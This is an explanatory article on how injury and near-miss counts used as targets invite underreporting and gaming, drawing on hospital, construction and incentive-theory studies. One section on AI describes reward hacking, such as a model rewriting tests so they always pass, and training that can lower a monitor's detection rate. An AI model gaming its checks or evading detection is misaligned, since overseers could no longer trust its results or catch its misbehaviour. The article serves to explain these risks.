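# Near-miss and injury counts as performance targets: underreporting, gaming and the case of AI

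## What a near-miss count measures

Building firms, shipping companies, hospitals, airlines and other organisations with dangerous work count minor injuries and near misses, which are accidents that almost happened. They use these counts to judge safety because the accidents they most want to prevent are too rare to judge by. Many also attach consequences to the counts. A crew may earn a bonus for a year without injuries, or a ship may have to send its head office a minimum number of reports every month. People can then meet the target by changing what they report or how they categorise it, without reducing the danger. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a related problem. They watch their models for small, frequent signs of misbehaviour in the hope of preventing rare and serious misbehaviour, and they can reward a model for not showing those signs.

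### Why organisations count events that hurt nobody

Serious accidents can be common across a country but very rare in any one workplace. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004), a study of how American health care should record its errors, notes that a single hospital department rarely if ever sees an error severely harm a patient, so its staff have almost nothing to count. Near misses are 7 to 100 times as frequent as harmful events, so a department can quickly collect enough reports to see which causes recur. Unlike accident records, these reports also show what stopped the error in time, such as a pharmacist querying a dose. Where injuries have become rare, a recent near miss on the same ward reminds staff that the danger is still there.

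Organisations that overlook such events can suffer serious accidents. After NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, investigators found that warning signs had appeared repeatedly before both accidents and that the agency's procedures had not shown how much risk they implied (Gnoni and Saleh, 2017, *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*).

All of this assumes that near misses and accidents have the same causes. Safety experts have mostly believed this since the 1930s, largely on anecdotal evidence, but the Institute of Medicine did not consider it established for health care. The best evidence it cited came from railways, where the failures behind near misses were mostly not statistically different from those behind accidents with injuries and damage. The evidence on medication errors was mixed. Poor knowledge of the drugs was a similar underlying cause in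 near misses and harmful errors, but massive overdoses tended to end as near misses, while modest ones were more likely to reach patients and harm them. A ward that studied only its near misses would therefore misjudge which errors reach patients.

### The terms

A precursor is any observable event or sign that people take to indicate the risk of a rarer and worse event. Gnoni and Saleh describe an accident as the last step in a sequence, and a precursor as the same sequence stopping early. A near miss is a sequence that stops late, an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a spanner slipping off a scaffold and landing a metre from a bricklayer. A hazard report describes a dangerous condition or practice, such as a loose board on that scaffold, whether or not it has led to an incident. Gnoni and Saleh concede that the boundaries between these categories are partly subjective.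 Someone on the site has to decide which category applies each time.

The recordable injury rate is the number of injuries that the rules require an employer to record, per fixed number of hours worked. In the United States an employer must record a work-related injury or illness if the worker loses consciousness, needs medical treatment beyond first aid, misses days of work, or has to move to restricted duties or another job. The rate is then

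recordable injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The recordable injury rate, abbreviated TRIR in the United States, is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a company with 3 recordable injuries in 350,000 hours, which has a rate of 1.71. A cut finger that needs four stitches raises the rate as much as a death does, and a falling girder that could have killed someone but missed isn't counted.

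Chance also affects the rate considerably. Hallowell and colleagues calculate that a company whose true rate is exactly 1 has a 37 percent chance of recording no injuries over 200,000 hours and an 18 percent chance of recording two. They also examined monthly records from ten construction organisations and found no association between the recordable injury rate and deaths. This finding weakens an old argument for tracking the rate, that minor and fatal injuries occur in fixed proportions and have the same causes. Deaths are rare enough that the analysis could have missed a weak association, but a company has little reason to assume that a falling injury rate means a falling risk of death.

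Two kinds of target use these numbers, one favouring low counts and the other high counts. A rate-based incentive rewards a low number or rate of reported injuries or events. For example, every member of a crew might get a gift voucher if the crew finishes the quarter with no recordable injury. A quota is a minimum number of near-miss or hazard reports that someone must submit in a period. *Hazard and Near-Miss Reporting* (Bhattacharya, 2019) describes a shipping company that required at least 30 hazard reports and two or three near-miss reports a month from each vessel, and in 2017 raised the hazard quota to 40.

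### From event to number

An event has to pass through several hands before it becomes part of a count. It happens, someone notices it, someone reports it, someone decides that it belongs to a category that counts, and someone adds it up. At each of the middle steps some events drop out:

count = true events × share noticed × share reported × share classified as countable

Each share is a fraction of the events that remain after the previous step. Suppose a factory has 200 near misses in a year. Workers notice 70 percent of them and report half of those they notice, and the safety office accepts 80 percent of the reports as near misses. The count is 200 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 56. The reporting share, the fraction of all events that somebody reported, is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent.

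Small changes in any of these factors can move the total, and different changes can produce the same total:

| What changes | True events | Noticed | Reported, if noticed | Countable | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 56 |
| Workers report less | 200 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | about 45 |
| Workers report less and danger grows | 250 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 56 |
| Workers notice more | 200 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 72 |

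In the second row, the count falls by a fifth although the factory is as dangerous as before. In the third, near misses rise by a quarter but the count stays the same. A manager who sees only the last column cannot tell these cases apart.

Real organisations seldom know the figures in the first column, which makes an American study of hospitals useful. Reviewers for the inspector general of the US health department had found 299 harm events among 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. The inspectors then asked the hospitals what had become of those events, and reported the results in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The hospitals returned surveys on 266 events, of which 49 percent had never entered an incident-reporting or surveillance system, according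 to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Staff had not considered what happened to be harm in 46 percent of the missed events, according to the summary in Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. The formula puts classification last, but nurses and doctors were already classifying events when they decided whether there was anything to report.

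A companion memorandum, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, examined how many of these events hospitals reported to outside authorities. Hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 events in the sample. Federal or state rules did not require them to report 79 of those, and they reported only 5 of the remaining 15. An official who counted the required reports would therefore have found 5 of the 266 events.

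The HHS Office of Inspector General's older *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that incident reporting systems captured 14 percent of harm events. The later study's figure of about half also includes events that hospitals picked up through other surveillance systems, so the difference between the two figures does not necessarily mean that incident reporting improved.

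### Why people do not report

Underreporting is also common outside hospitals. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20 and 91 percent of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses to management or to a compensation programme. The range is wide partly because the studies asked different questions. The lowest figure comes from apprentice carpenters asked whether they had told their employer about any work injury or illness, and the highest from nursing-home workers asked whether they had filed a compensation claim for low back pain.

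In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004) sorted the reasons for not reporting incidents, as given in earlier literature, into four groups. People fear punishment or embarrassment, expect management to do nothing, regard the risk as part of the job, or find the form too long and the shift too busy. Kyung and colleagues found much the same in their review, and added that some workers do not know how to report. Loyalty matters too. A researcher's list of possible reasons for not reporting an incident, offered to British train drivers, included not wanting to get somebody else into trouble.

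Removing the fear of reporting does not solve underreporting, judging by van der Schaaf and Kanse's study of a Dutch chemical plant. The plant guaranteed that nobody would suffer for reporting, and its 200 or so employees and the contract workers filed about two reports a day. Yet a sample of 50 reports contained very few mistakes made by the person reporting. The researchers asked the operators on one shift to keep a confidential diary for 15 working days and record every error they made and corrected. Twenty-one operators recorded 33 such errors, of which they would have reported three.

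The operators' reasons surprised managers and safety staff at the plant, some of whom had expected fear or shame. No operator mentioned either. The operators wrote that there was nothing to learn from the event, that they had fixed it themselves, that nothing had come of it, or that the reporting system was not meant for such events. But they also judged that these errors, if nobody had caught them, could have been as serious as the incidents normally reported at the plant. The study was small and relied on what operators thought they would have done, but it suggests that a reporting system with willing contributors can miss about nine in ten events of a particular kind, and that managers may misjudge why.

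Some industries avoid part of the difficulty by recording events automatically. Airlines routinely check flight recorder data for moments when an aircraft went outside its normal limits, as Gnoni and Saleh note. This doesn't require pilots to report anything, though someone must still choose the limits.

### Which way the number should go

A rise in near-miss reports can mean more danger or more candour, so fewer reports are not clearly better, as fewer injuries are. Van der Schaaf found this problem in industry, in work from 1992 that Bhattacharya summarises. At one chemical plant, near-miss reports rose by 300 percent with no evidence that the plant had become safer. At another site, reports declined after senior managers announced that a high number of reports was associated with poor safety. The number of near misses most likely did not change, so the site had the same dangers and less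 information about them. Van der Schaaf concluded that managers should not use the number of reports to judge an organisation's performance at all.

Companies also disagree about whether the number of near-miss reports should rise or fall. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (Phimister et al., 2003) drew on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites. Eleven of the sites wanted the number to rise or hold steady over time, and the other nine either had no view or wanted it to fall. Another study that Bhattacharya cites covered 129 ships and found an average of nine near-miss reports per ship a year. The shipowners in that study preferred to judge safety by accidents, because they said nobody can hide those. That is reasonable for serious accidents such as sinkings, but they are too rare for a count to be useful, and minor injuries such as a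 sprained wrist can be hidden.

Both camps can be right under this formula, because a count can rise either when workers notice and report more, which is good news, or when more events happen, which is bad news. Readers can use the count to judge danger only if they have reason to think that the three shares have stayed the same.

### Precursors in AI systems

Developers train many AI models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the output, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a faulty program, and scored on whether the program passes a set of tests, may rewrite the tests so that they always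 pass.

Developers look for such behaviour mainly in the model's chain of thought, which is the text it produces while working towards an answer, and in the activity inside the model as it computes. The chain of thought sometimes contains an open plan to cheat, but it may not be a full or faithful record of how the model arrived at its output. A detector is a classifier or second model that flags suspected misbehaviour from either source, and its detection rate is the fraction of misbehaviour it flags. A held-out detector is one that developers keep out of training and use only to check the result.

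Reward hacking on a coding exercise does little damage, but developers count it much as hospitals count near misses, because the behaviour they fear most is rarer and they would rather not wait for it. Such behaviour includes a model sabotaging a safety test or deceiving its operators about something important. Like hospitals, developers must assume that the small events and the large ones have common causes. Their counts also depend on how many events are detected, as well as how many occur. If a model cheats 1,000 times, a detector that catches 80 percent of cases flags 800, while one that catches 40 percent flags 400. A worker who doesn't report a near miss usually has a motive, such as fear or a dislike of forms. Reinforcement learning can lower the detection rate without any such motive, because it makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and cheating that the detector misses can score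 as well as honest work.

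## How a reward for low counts can cut reports instead of risk

A count of injuries or near misses may track danger fairly well while nobody gains or loses by it. A bonus or penalty tied to the count gives people a reason to change it, and the easiest way to do that may leave the danger unchanged. Scholars noticed this problem in other statistics in the 1970s, and economists have since worked out when paying people for a number improves what it is meant to measure.

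### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Central banks had set targets for measures of the money supply, and the relationships that had made those measures useful for prediction then broke down. The oil shock and property crash of 1973 and 1974 would have disturbed those relationships anyway, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. The economist Charles Goodhart had these breakdowns in mind when he remarked at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a regularity in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". By his own account in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), he meant this as a humorous, throwaway line.

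Goodhart's law applies to statistical regularities that are real but, as Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, can depend heavily on the institutions of the period the data come from. A shipping company might find that its ships with few injury reports are its safer ships, using records from years when captains were not penalized for reporting. If it then ties captains' pay to the number of reports, captains have a new reason not to report injuries, and the relationship in the old records may no longer hold.

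The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a social indicator, such as a crime figure or test score, to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. This is known as Campbell's law. His examples included American police departments under pressure to solve a high proportion of crimes. Officers could raise the proportion by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. Some burglars caught in the act got lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, possibly including ones they had not committed. The target therefore damaged the justice system as well as the statistic. Campbell took this evidence seriously but described it as mostly anecdotal.

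Neither law is enough to predict how large the distortion will be or when a target will work as intended. That requires a model of what people can do and what they would give up by choosing each option.

### Paying for one task among several

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models an employer whose worker divides effort between several tasks. The employer cannot see the effort, so it pays a fixed wage plus a commission on imperfect measures of the results. The commission encourages hard work but draws effort away from tasks the employer cannot measure. In the paper's leading example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

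Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only task 1. The best commission on task 1 is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more burdensome work on one task makes the other. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the errors in measuring task 1. When the tasks compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is positive and the best commission falls. It can fall to zero even if the employer measures task 1 perfectly.

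Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can easily measure lateness but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the unmeasured qualities are essential, and every hour the builder spends on them is taken from finishing on time, the best contract pays a fixed sum.

A site supervisor is in a similar position. The firm wants few injuries and wants to hear about the ones that happen, but it can measure only the injuries that reach its records. The conflict is sharper than the teacher's because every honest report makes the measured result worse. A bonus may still be worthwhile. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when an agent can spend resources on manipulating the measure, the employer should weigh that waste against the extra genuine work the bonus produces.

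A measure is distorted if it rewards the wrong mixture of actions, and the economist George Baker used an angle to express how distorted it is. One arrow represents how much each action contributes to what the employer wants, and another represents how much each action improves the measure. If the arrows point the same way, the measure may be noisy but it isn't distorted. If an hour of prevention and an hour of concealment improve the injury figures equally, but only prevention has any value to the employer, the arrows are 45 degrees apart. A worker paid on those figures divides effort equally between prevention and concealment, assuming that both get harder at the same steady rate as the worker does more of them. The employer can then get at most half the net benefit it could get by paying for prevention directly.

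### Preventing an event or keeping quiet about it

A smaller model shows which choice a given bonus favours. A manager expects a certain event to happen unless somebody prevents it, and the company pays a bonus, b, for each report that it does not receive. The manager has three options:

- Prevent the event, at a cost of c. The gain is b − c.
- Let it happen and keep quiet. If the chance of discovery is p and the penalty is F, the expected gain is b − pF.
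- Let it happen and report it. The gain is zero.

Suppose that preventing an event costs 2,000 and the penalty for concealing one is 5,000. If the chance of discovery is 5 percent, the expected penalty for concealing an event is 250, which is less than the cost of preventing it.

| Chance of discovery | Bonus | Gain from prevention | Gain from silence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | −1,500 | 250 | Keep quiet |
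| 5% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,750 | Keep quiet |
| 50% | 500 | −1,500 | −2,000 | Report |
| 50% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 500 | Prevent |

Raising the bonus from 500 to 3,000 makes prevention worth paying for, but not reporting incidents is still more profitable, because the bonus adds the same amount to both options. Prevention is cheaper only if its cost, c, is less than the expected penalty for not reporting, pF. Here, that requires a chance of discovery above 40 percent. At a 5 percent chance, the company would need a penalty of more than 40,000. The same comparison applies to an AI model whose score drops when a detector flags its output.

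The order of events makes the problem worse, because a manager has to pay for prevention beforehand, often without knowing whether anything would have gone wrong. Once an event has happened, the manager can only report it or stay silent. In the last row of the table, staying silent about an event that prevention didn't stop still gains the manager 500, so the manager invests in prevention and then hides the failures. Reporting becomes the better choice only when the chance of discovery exceeds 60 percent.

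The company can improve on this by taking back the bonus whenever it discovers a concealed event. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, staying silent has an expected value of 0.5 × 3,000 − 0.5 × 5,000, or −1,000, so the manager does better to report. If the chance is 5 percent, taking back the bonus makes little difference, because staying silent is still worth 2,600.

### Which events disappear

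Some events are easier to discover than others. The chance of discovery might be 1 percent for a spanner that lands a metre from a bricklayer and leaves no trace, 20 percent for a sprained wrist, and 95 percent for a broken leg that needs an ambulance. If the penalty for being caught is 5,000, the expected penalties for concealing these events are 50, 1,000 and 4,750. If preventing any of them costs 2,000 and the bonus is 3,000, the manager gains most by preventing the broken leg and concealing the other two, so the bonus improves safety only where an injury is hard to hide.

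When a reward discourages reporting, events that leave no trace should disappear from the records first, starting with near misses and then injuries that a worker can treat at home. If the danger stays the same, serious events should also make up a larger share of the records. Suppose a site has 40 minor and 4 serious injuries a year, and records 30 of the minor ones and all 4 serious ones. If a bonus then cuts the recorded minor injuries to 12 without changing how many people are hurt, the recorded ratio of minor to serious injuries falls from 7.5 to 3, while the true ratio remains 10.

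An improvement that reduced all injuries by the same proportion would leave that ratio unchanged. But the number of minor injuries per serious one can also fall for innocent reasons. If the site hands out better gloves, it will have fewer cut fingers and the same number of falls from scaffolding. A drop in the ratio is therefore grounds for suspicion, and records that nobody had a reason to keep low can help show whether injuries are going unreported.

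### When a high count earns the reward

A quota for reports reverses the incentive, because each report brings the crew closer to its target. This helps when workers would otherwise not bother to fill in the form, but it also changes which reports take the least effort to produce.

Suppose we measure the burden of filing a report in points. For a sailor, a genuine near-miss report means 100 points of lost time, embarrassment and awkward questions. An invented report about a wet floor takes a few minutes, or 10 points, and carries a 2 percent chance of a 500-point penalty, which adds an expected 10 points for a total of 20. A trivial but true report may be even less of a burden, since it carries no risk of punishment. If the company counts all three equally, the sailor has little reason to choose the informative one.

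A crew can also honestly report only as many hazards as it finds. The shipping company that Bhattacharya studied eventually required 40 hazard reports a month from each vessel. A crew that finds only 25 hazards worth reporting must divide them into smaller ones, repeat old ones or make up the other 15. Once a crew has filed 40, it gains nothing from filing another that month, so it may wait until the next month to report a hazard that already exists.

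### When a target brings real improvement

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a scoring rule can produce the effort it is meant to encourage, such as studying for a test. In their classroom example, the teacher sees a test score and a homework score. Studying raises both, cheating on the test raises only the test score, and looking up homework answers online raises only the homework score.

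Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each of two scores, while an hour of either kind of cheating adds 3 points to only one. If the teacher grades on the test score or the other score alone, cheating earns more than studying. If the teacher adds the scores together, an hour of studying earns 4 points and an hour of cheating earns 3, so the student studies.

This stops working if cheating is easy enough. If cheating adds 5 points an hour, the student can match the gains from an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each kind of cheating, and use the remaining 12 minutes to gain more points. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no rule that rewards higher scores will then make the student study. If no such substitution saves time, rewarding a weighted sum of the scores is enough to make the student study.

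A building firm could apply this by pairing its injury count with unannounced scaffold inspections. Sound scaffolding improves both results, whereas leaving a sprained wrist out of the log improves only the injury count. The firm would need to know roughly how much each kind of effort affects each result, as the model assumes. Its workers may also know less than the model assumes. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) covers people who do not fully understand the rule or its causes, and who try to pass a threshold with reasonably high probability. A bonus for zero injuries sets such a threshold.

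Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate gaming from improvement by what happens to the quality that the evaluator cares about:

improvement = average quality after people respond to the rule − average quality before

A rule encourages improvement if people's responses to it increase the quality it is meant to reward. Otherwise, it encourages gaming. For example, an employer might favour programmers with many contributions to open-source software. This rule raises skill if contributing makes people better programmers, but not if skilled programmers simply contribute more.

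An injury log resembles the second case, since danger causes the entries and deleting one makes nobody safer. Yet Miller and colleagues show that rewarding a mere sign can still bring improvement if changing the cause and the sign together is easier than changing the sign alone. A firm can hardly hide a death, so preventing deaths may be the easiest way to avoid recording them. A near-miss report can also improve safety itself, if the firm repairs a loose board because somebody reported it.

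Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is as hard as working out what causes what. A safety manager who wants a bonus to reduce serious accidents therefore still has to work out which actions prevent them.

### How much of the bonus rewards luck

Even if workers reported every injury, chance would make many injury bonuses a poor reward for safety. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the recordable injury rate in private industry at 2.3 per 100 full-time workers in 2025. A crew of 20 full-time workers with that rate would average 0.46 injuries a year and have a 63 percent chance of recording none. That chance would be 79 percent at half the injury rate and 40 percent at twice the rate. A yearly bonus for zero injuries would therefore go to many of the more dangerous crews and miss about a fifth of the safer ones.

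Luck also makes it more tempting to hide injuries. If the bonus is 1,000, halving the danger raises the average crew's expected reward by only about 160, while hiding a single injury on the last day of the year can save the whole bonus.

Larger firms have steadier injury rates, but often not steady enough for a reliable comparison. Hallowell and colleagues compare a company that has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours with one that has 24 in 6 million. Their rates are 1.4 and 0.8, so the second looks almost twice as safe. The 95 percent confidence intervals, which show the range of true rates compatible with each record, run from 0.69 to 2.95 and from 0.54 to 1.19. These records are not enough to show which company is safer. A company would need about 300 million hours of work to estimate a rate of 1 to within 0.05 either way.

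Hallowell and colleagues also tested whether the construction firms' past rates predicted later ones. Their best model succeeded in only 2 to 4 percent of trials, and they concluded that the rate is 96 to 98 percent random. That may overstate the role of chance, because past rates can also fail to predict real changes in safety. Still, they needed more than 100 months of data for reasonable predictions, far longer than a typical bonus period. A noisier rate also calls for a smaller bonus under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, in which the best commission for a worker who dislikes risk falls as the measurement error σ² rises.

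### Honesty, repeated dealings and pride in the work

The cost comparison assumes a manager who cares only about money. Many people would feel bad about hiding an injury, whether or not anyone found out. If a manager would find that guilt as bad as losing 2,000, the total cost of hiding the injury in the first example rises from 250 to 2,250. Prevention at 2,000 is then cheaper, and the bonus of 3,000 works as intended. A workforce that includes such people will lose fewer reports than the simple model predicts.

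Honest people can still underreport when leaving out an event doesn't feel dishonest to them. In van der Schaaf and Kanse's study of a chemical plant, operators had no bonus at stake but still left out errors because they saw nothing to learn from them. A bonus for low counts gives people like them another reason to decide that an event was too small to report.

Hiding events can become riskier when a manager has to report repeatedly. A manager who hides 20 events, each with a 5 percent chance of discovery, has a 64 percent chance that at least one comes to light. If a single discovery costs the manager a job worth 100,000, hiding each event has an expected cost of 5,000, and prevention is the better choice. But people also learn over time which events nobody checks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the worker chooses effort once, though they show that their solution also holds when the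 worker sees the results so far and adjusts effort continuously. That version does not include a reputation for candour that the worker could lose.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that workers enjoy their work up to a point, so they may put effort into tasks that nobody measures even on a fixed wage. Workers also want to avoid getting hurt. If avoiding an injury is worth 1,900 to a roofer, a safeguard that costs 2,000 has a net cost of 100, less than the 250 cost of staying silent. A manager in a distant office doesn't share the roofer's risk, so the manager may find silence cheaper at the same bonus.

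## Injury-free bonuses, discipline and unreported injuries

An employer might pay each worker $100 for a year without a reported injury, or give the crew a lunch, gift cards or a place in a prize draw. Some employers also discipline workers who get hurt, or send them for drug tests. All of these can give workers a reason not to report an injury, but the evidence of underreporting is much stronger for punishment than for rewards.

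### Who offers rewards, and for what

*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimated that a quarter of American manufacturers had a safety incentive programme in 2010. GAO surveyed a representative sample of worksites with at least 11 employees. About 22 percent had rate-based incentives, which reward low rates of reported injuries, and 14 percent rewarded workers for safe behaviour, such as suggesting an improvement or wearing protective gear. Rate-based incentives were most common at large sites. About 45 percent of manufacturers with 250 or more workers had them, compared with about 13 percent of those with fewer than 50.

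Nearly three-quarters of the manufacturers with rate-based incentives rewarded workers for having no reported injuries or illnesses, so reporting a single sprained wrist could mean losing the whole reward.

Supervisors can also have money at stake, and they are well placed to influence what their workers report. About a fifth of manufacturers with rate-based incentives offered them to supervisors. Customers add to the pressure when they ask for injury rates before signing a contract. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38 percent of those whose customers had asked for their rates used rate-based incentives, compared with 13 percent of the others. Firm size may explain the difference, since large firms are more likely to have incentives and customers may ask them for their rates more often.

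Sometimes a whole company stands to gain from low injury counts. Southern California Edison, an electricity company, gave back $35 million in safety incentive money from the state after unreported injuries came to light in 2004, according to *Hidden Tragedy* (2008), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Education and Labor. The company investigated and concluded that its safety incentive programme may have discouraged some reporting.

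Some companies also paid bonuses for low injury counts before major accidents. BP tied workers' bonuses at its Texas City refinery to low injury rates before the 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. After a gas release killed four workers at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the bonus structure may have discouraged workers from reporting injuries and near misses, according to ISHN's *The good, the bad and the ugly of workplace programs*. Neither investigation measured how many reports the bonuses suppressed.

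### Discipline and drug tests

Penalties are more common than prizes. GAO estimated that almost 70 percent of manufacturers had a demerit system, which disciplines workers for unsafe behaviour, and that 56 percent tested workers for drugs or alcohol after an incident.

A demerit system doesn't have to discourage reporting. If a supervisor warns everyone caught without a helmet, a worker loses nothing extra by reporting an injury. The cement company Buzzi Unicem USA had a riskier policy. According to the House Committee on Education and Labor, it set out three disciplinary steps, ending in dismissal, for workers who broke a safety rule and needed medical treatment as a result. Workers who broke the same rule but didn't need treatment would not move closer to dismissal under this policy.

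Drug tests differ in the same way. Workers who are tested only after reporting an injury can avoid the test by staying silent, but hiding a cut hand gains little for those who face random tests all year. GAO found one study of this effect, which Morantz and Mas conducted at a large retail chain. The study found evidence that testing after accidents may discourage workers from reporting minor injuries that are easy to hide.

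### When one injury costs the whole crew its prize

A team prize raises the cost of reporting an injury. Suppose each member of a crew of 20 will receive $100 if nobody reports one. A roofer who reports a sprain loses $100 and costs the other 19 workers a total of $1,900, which can discourage reporting even if nobody threatens the roofer.

The same prize can encourage workers to look after each other, since it gives everyone a reason to fix a loose guardrail. But after somebody falls and is hurt, the crew can keep the prize only if nobody reports the injury. Once somebody reports one, the crew has lost the prize, so it no longer affects safety or reporting until the next period begins.

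GAO interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials, several of whom worried that rewards would lead workers to hide injuries. They expected this to happen most often when the injury was minor or easy to conceal and the reward was relatively large, and they thought team rewards made the problem worse.

Builders of the new eastern span of the San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge worked under such a scheme. When a crew finished its work on one of the bridge's foundation boxes, each welder could earn $200 to $600 and the foreman could earn double. The amount depended on speed and productivity, but a recordable injury cancelled the bonus. The California State Auditor's *San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge Worker Safety* (2006) describes the scheme as part of an investigation of the main contractor, a joint venture called KFM. Superintendents' bonuses also depended partly on injuries among the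 workers they supervised.

Arne Paulson, a foreman on the project, recalled that if someone reported an injury, the crew lost its barbecue and tool prizes, and everyone would want to know who was responsible. A welder said that men cleaned metal splinters out of their own eyes, or had colleagues do it, instead of reporting the injury. The House Committee on Education and Labor reprinted both accounts.

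KFM's recordable injury rate for 2004 was 1.47, while other large bridge projects in the area averaged 8.67. KFM had recorded 23 injuries by September 2005. The California State Auditor found signs of 15 more that might have been recordable, which KFM disputed. The state's workplace safety agency then cited KFM for failing to record, or inaccurately recording, as many as 13 injuries, according to EHS Today's *Bay Bridge Contractor Failed to Report Injuries, Cal/OSHA Concludes* (2006). The penalties totaled $5,790, which was less than the top prize for a crew of ten welders.

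Underreporting on that scale cannot explain KFM's low rate. Adding all 15 injuries would raise its total by about two-thirds and still leave its rate at less than half that of the other projects. KFM may have been safer, or the auditor may have missed many more injuries. Only 139 of the 565 current and former workers the auditor surveyed replied, and 47 of those who replied praised the company's safety programme.

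The survey also suggests that workers worried more about retaliation than about the prizes. Of the 52 respondents who had been hurt, 24 said they had felt pressure not to report it. Fourteen workers feared losing their jobs or some milder retaliation. Five mentioned incentives as a reason for not reporting, although the survey had not asked about them.

### Comparing the official log with workers' accounts

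Researchers can find out how many injuries are missing from a log by asking the workers. Pransky and colleagues did this at three industrial facilities in *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999), using questionnaires and interviews with 110 workers who did similar tasks. They also interviewed managers and safety staff.

Fewer than 5 percent of the workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, though over 85 percent had experienced symptoms that they linked to their work, and half had persistent problems. Comparing these figures exaggerates underreporting, because an aching shoulder isn't necessarily a recordable injury. The 30 percent who had lost time or worked under restrictions because of their condition are a better comparison, since an employer normally has to record such cases if work caused them. At most about one in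 six of those cases had reached the official records.

Workers mostly gave reasons for not reporting injuries that were familiar from other studies, such as fear of reprisals, and some did not want to lose their usual job. Managers left injuries out because they wanted to reach a target of no reported injuries, and some misunderstood which injuries they had to record.

Pransky and colleagues judged that safety incentives had an indirect but significant effect on reporting. They could not measure its size because they did not compare the facilities with similar ones without incentives. They called for such a comparison, or for figures from before and after an employer introduced a scheme.

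### Punishment compared with prizes

A survey of apprentice carpenters provides the clearest comparison between punishing injured workers and rewarding injury-free ones. *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) describes an anonymous questionnaire handed out at three union training programmes in the Chicago and St Louis areas. The 1,020 apprentices who replied were 85 percent of those approached.

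Fifty-eight percent of the apprentices worked on a site with a safety incentive or a negative consequence for getting hurt. Most of them faced a drug test after an injury. Sixteen percent worked under a reward scheme, and 7 percent worked on a site that disciplined injured workers or threatened to.

The apprentices also estimated how often people on their site reported injuries. Fewer than half said always or most of the time, and over 30 percent said rarely or almost never. The answers varied with the site's policies:

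| Policy on the site | Apprentices under it | Share who said people usually reported injuries | Ratio to sites without the policy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline for getting hurt | 70 | 24% | 0.51 (0.34 to 0.78) |
| Drug test after an injury | 470 | 50% | 1.14 (0.99 to 1.30) |
| Prizes for individuals | 138 | 56% | 1.23 (1.04 to 1.46) |
| Prizes for crews | 84 | 57% | 1.26 (1.03 to 1.53) |
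| Rewards for supervisors | 58 | 47% | 1.00 (0.75 to 1.33) |

In this survey, injury reporting was about half as common where injured workers faced discipline. It was slightly more common where individuals or crews could win prizes than elsewhere.

The apprentices' confidence about reporting followed the same pattern. Only 30 percent of those on sites with discipline felt they could report an injury without worrying about their job. The figure was 63 percent on sites with individual prizes, almost the same as for the whole sample.

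These are apprentices' impressions of their coworkers, and Lipscomb and colleagues did not compare them with injury records. The estimate for discipline rests on only 70 people. Sites that offered prizes were more likely to coach workers after an injury and may have been better run in other ways, so prizes could have reduced reporting while good management at the same sites increased it. Lipscomb and colleagues warned against taking the lack of an association as evidence that incentives had no effect.

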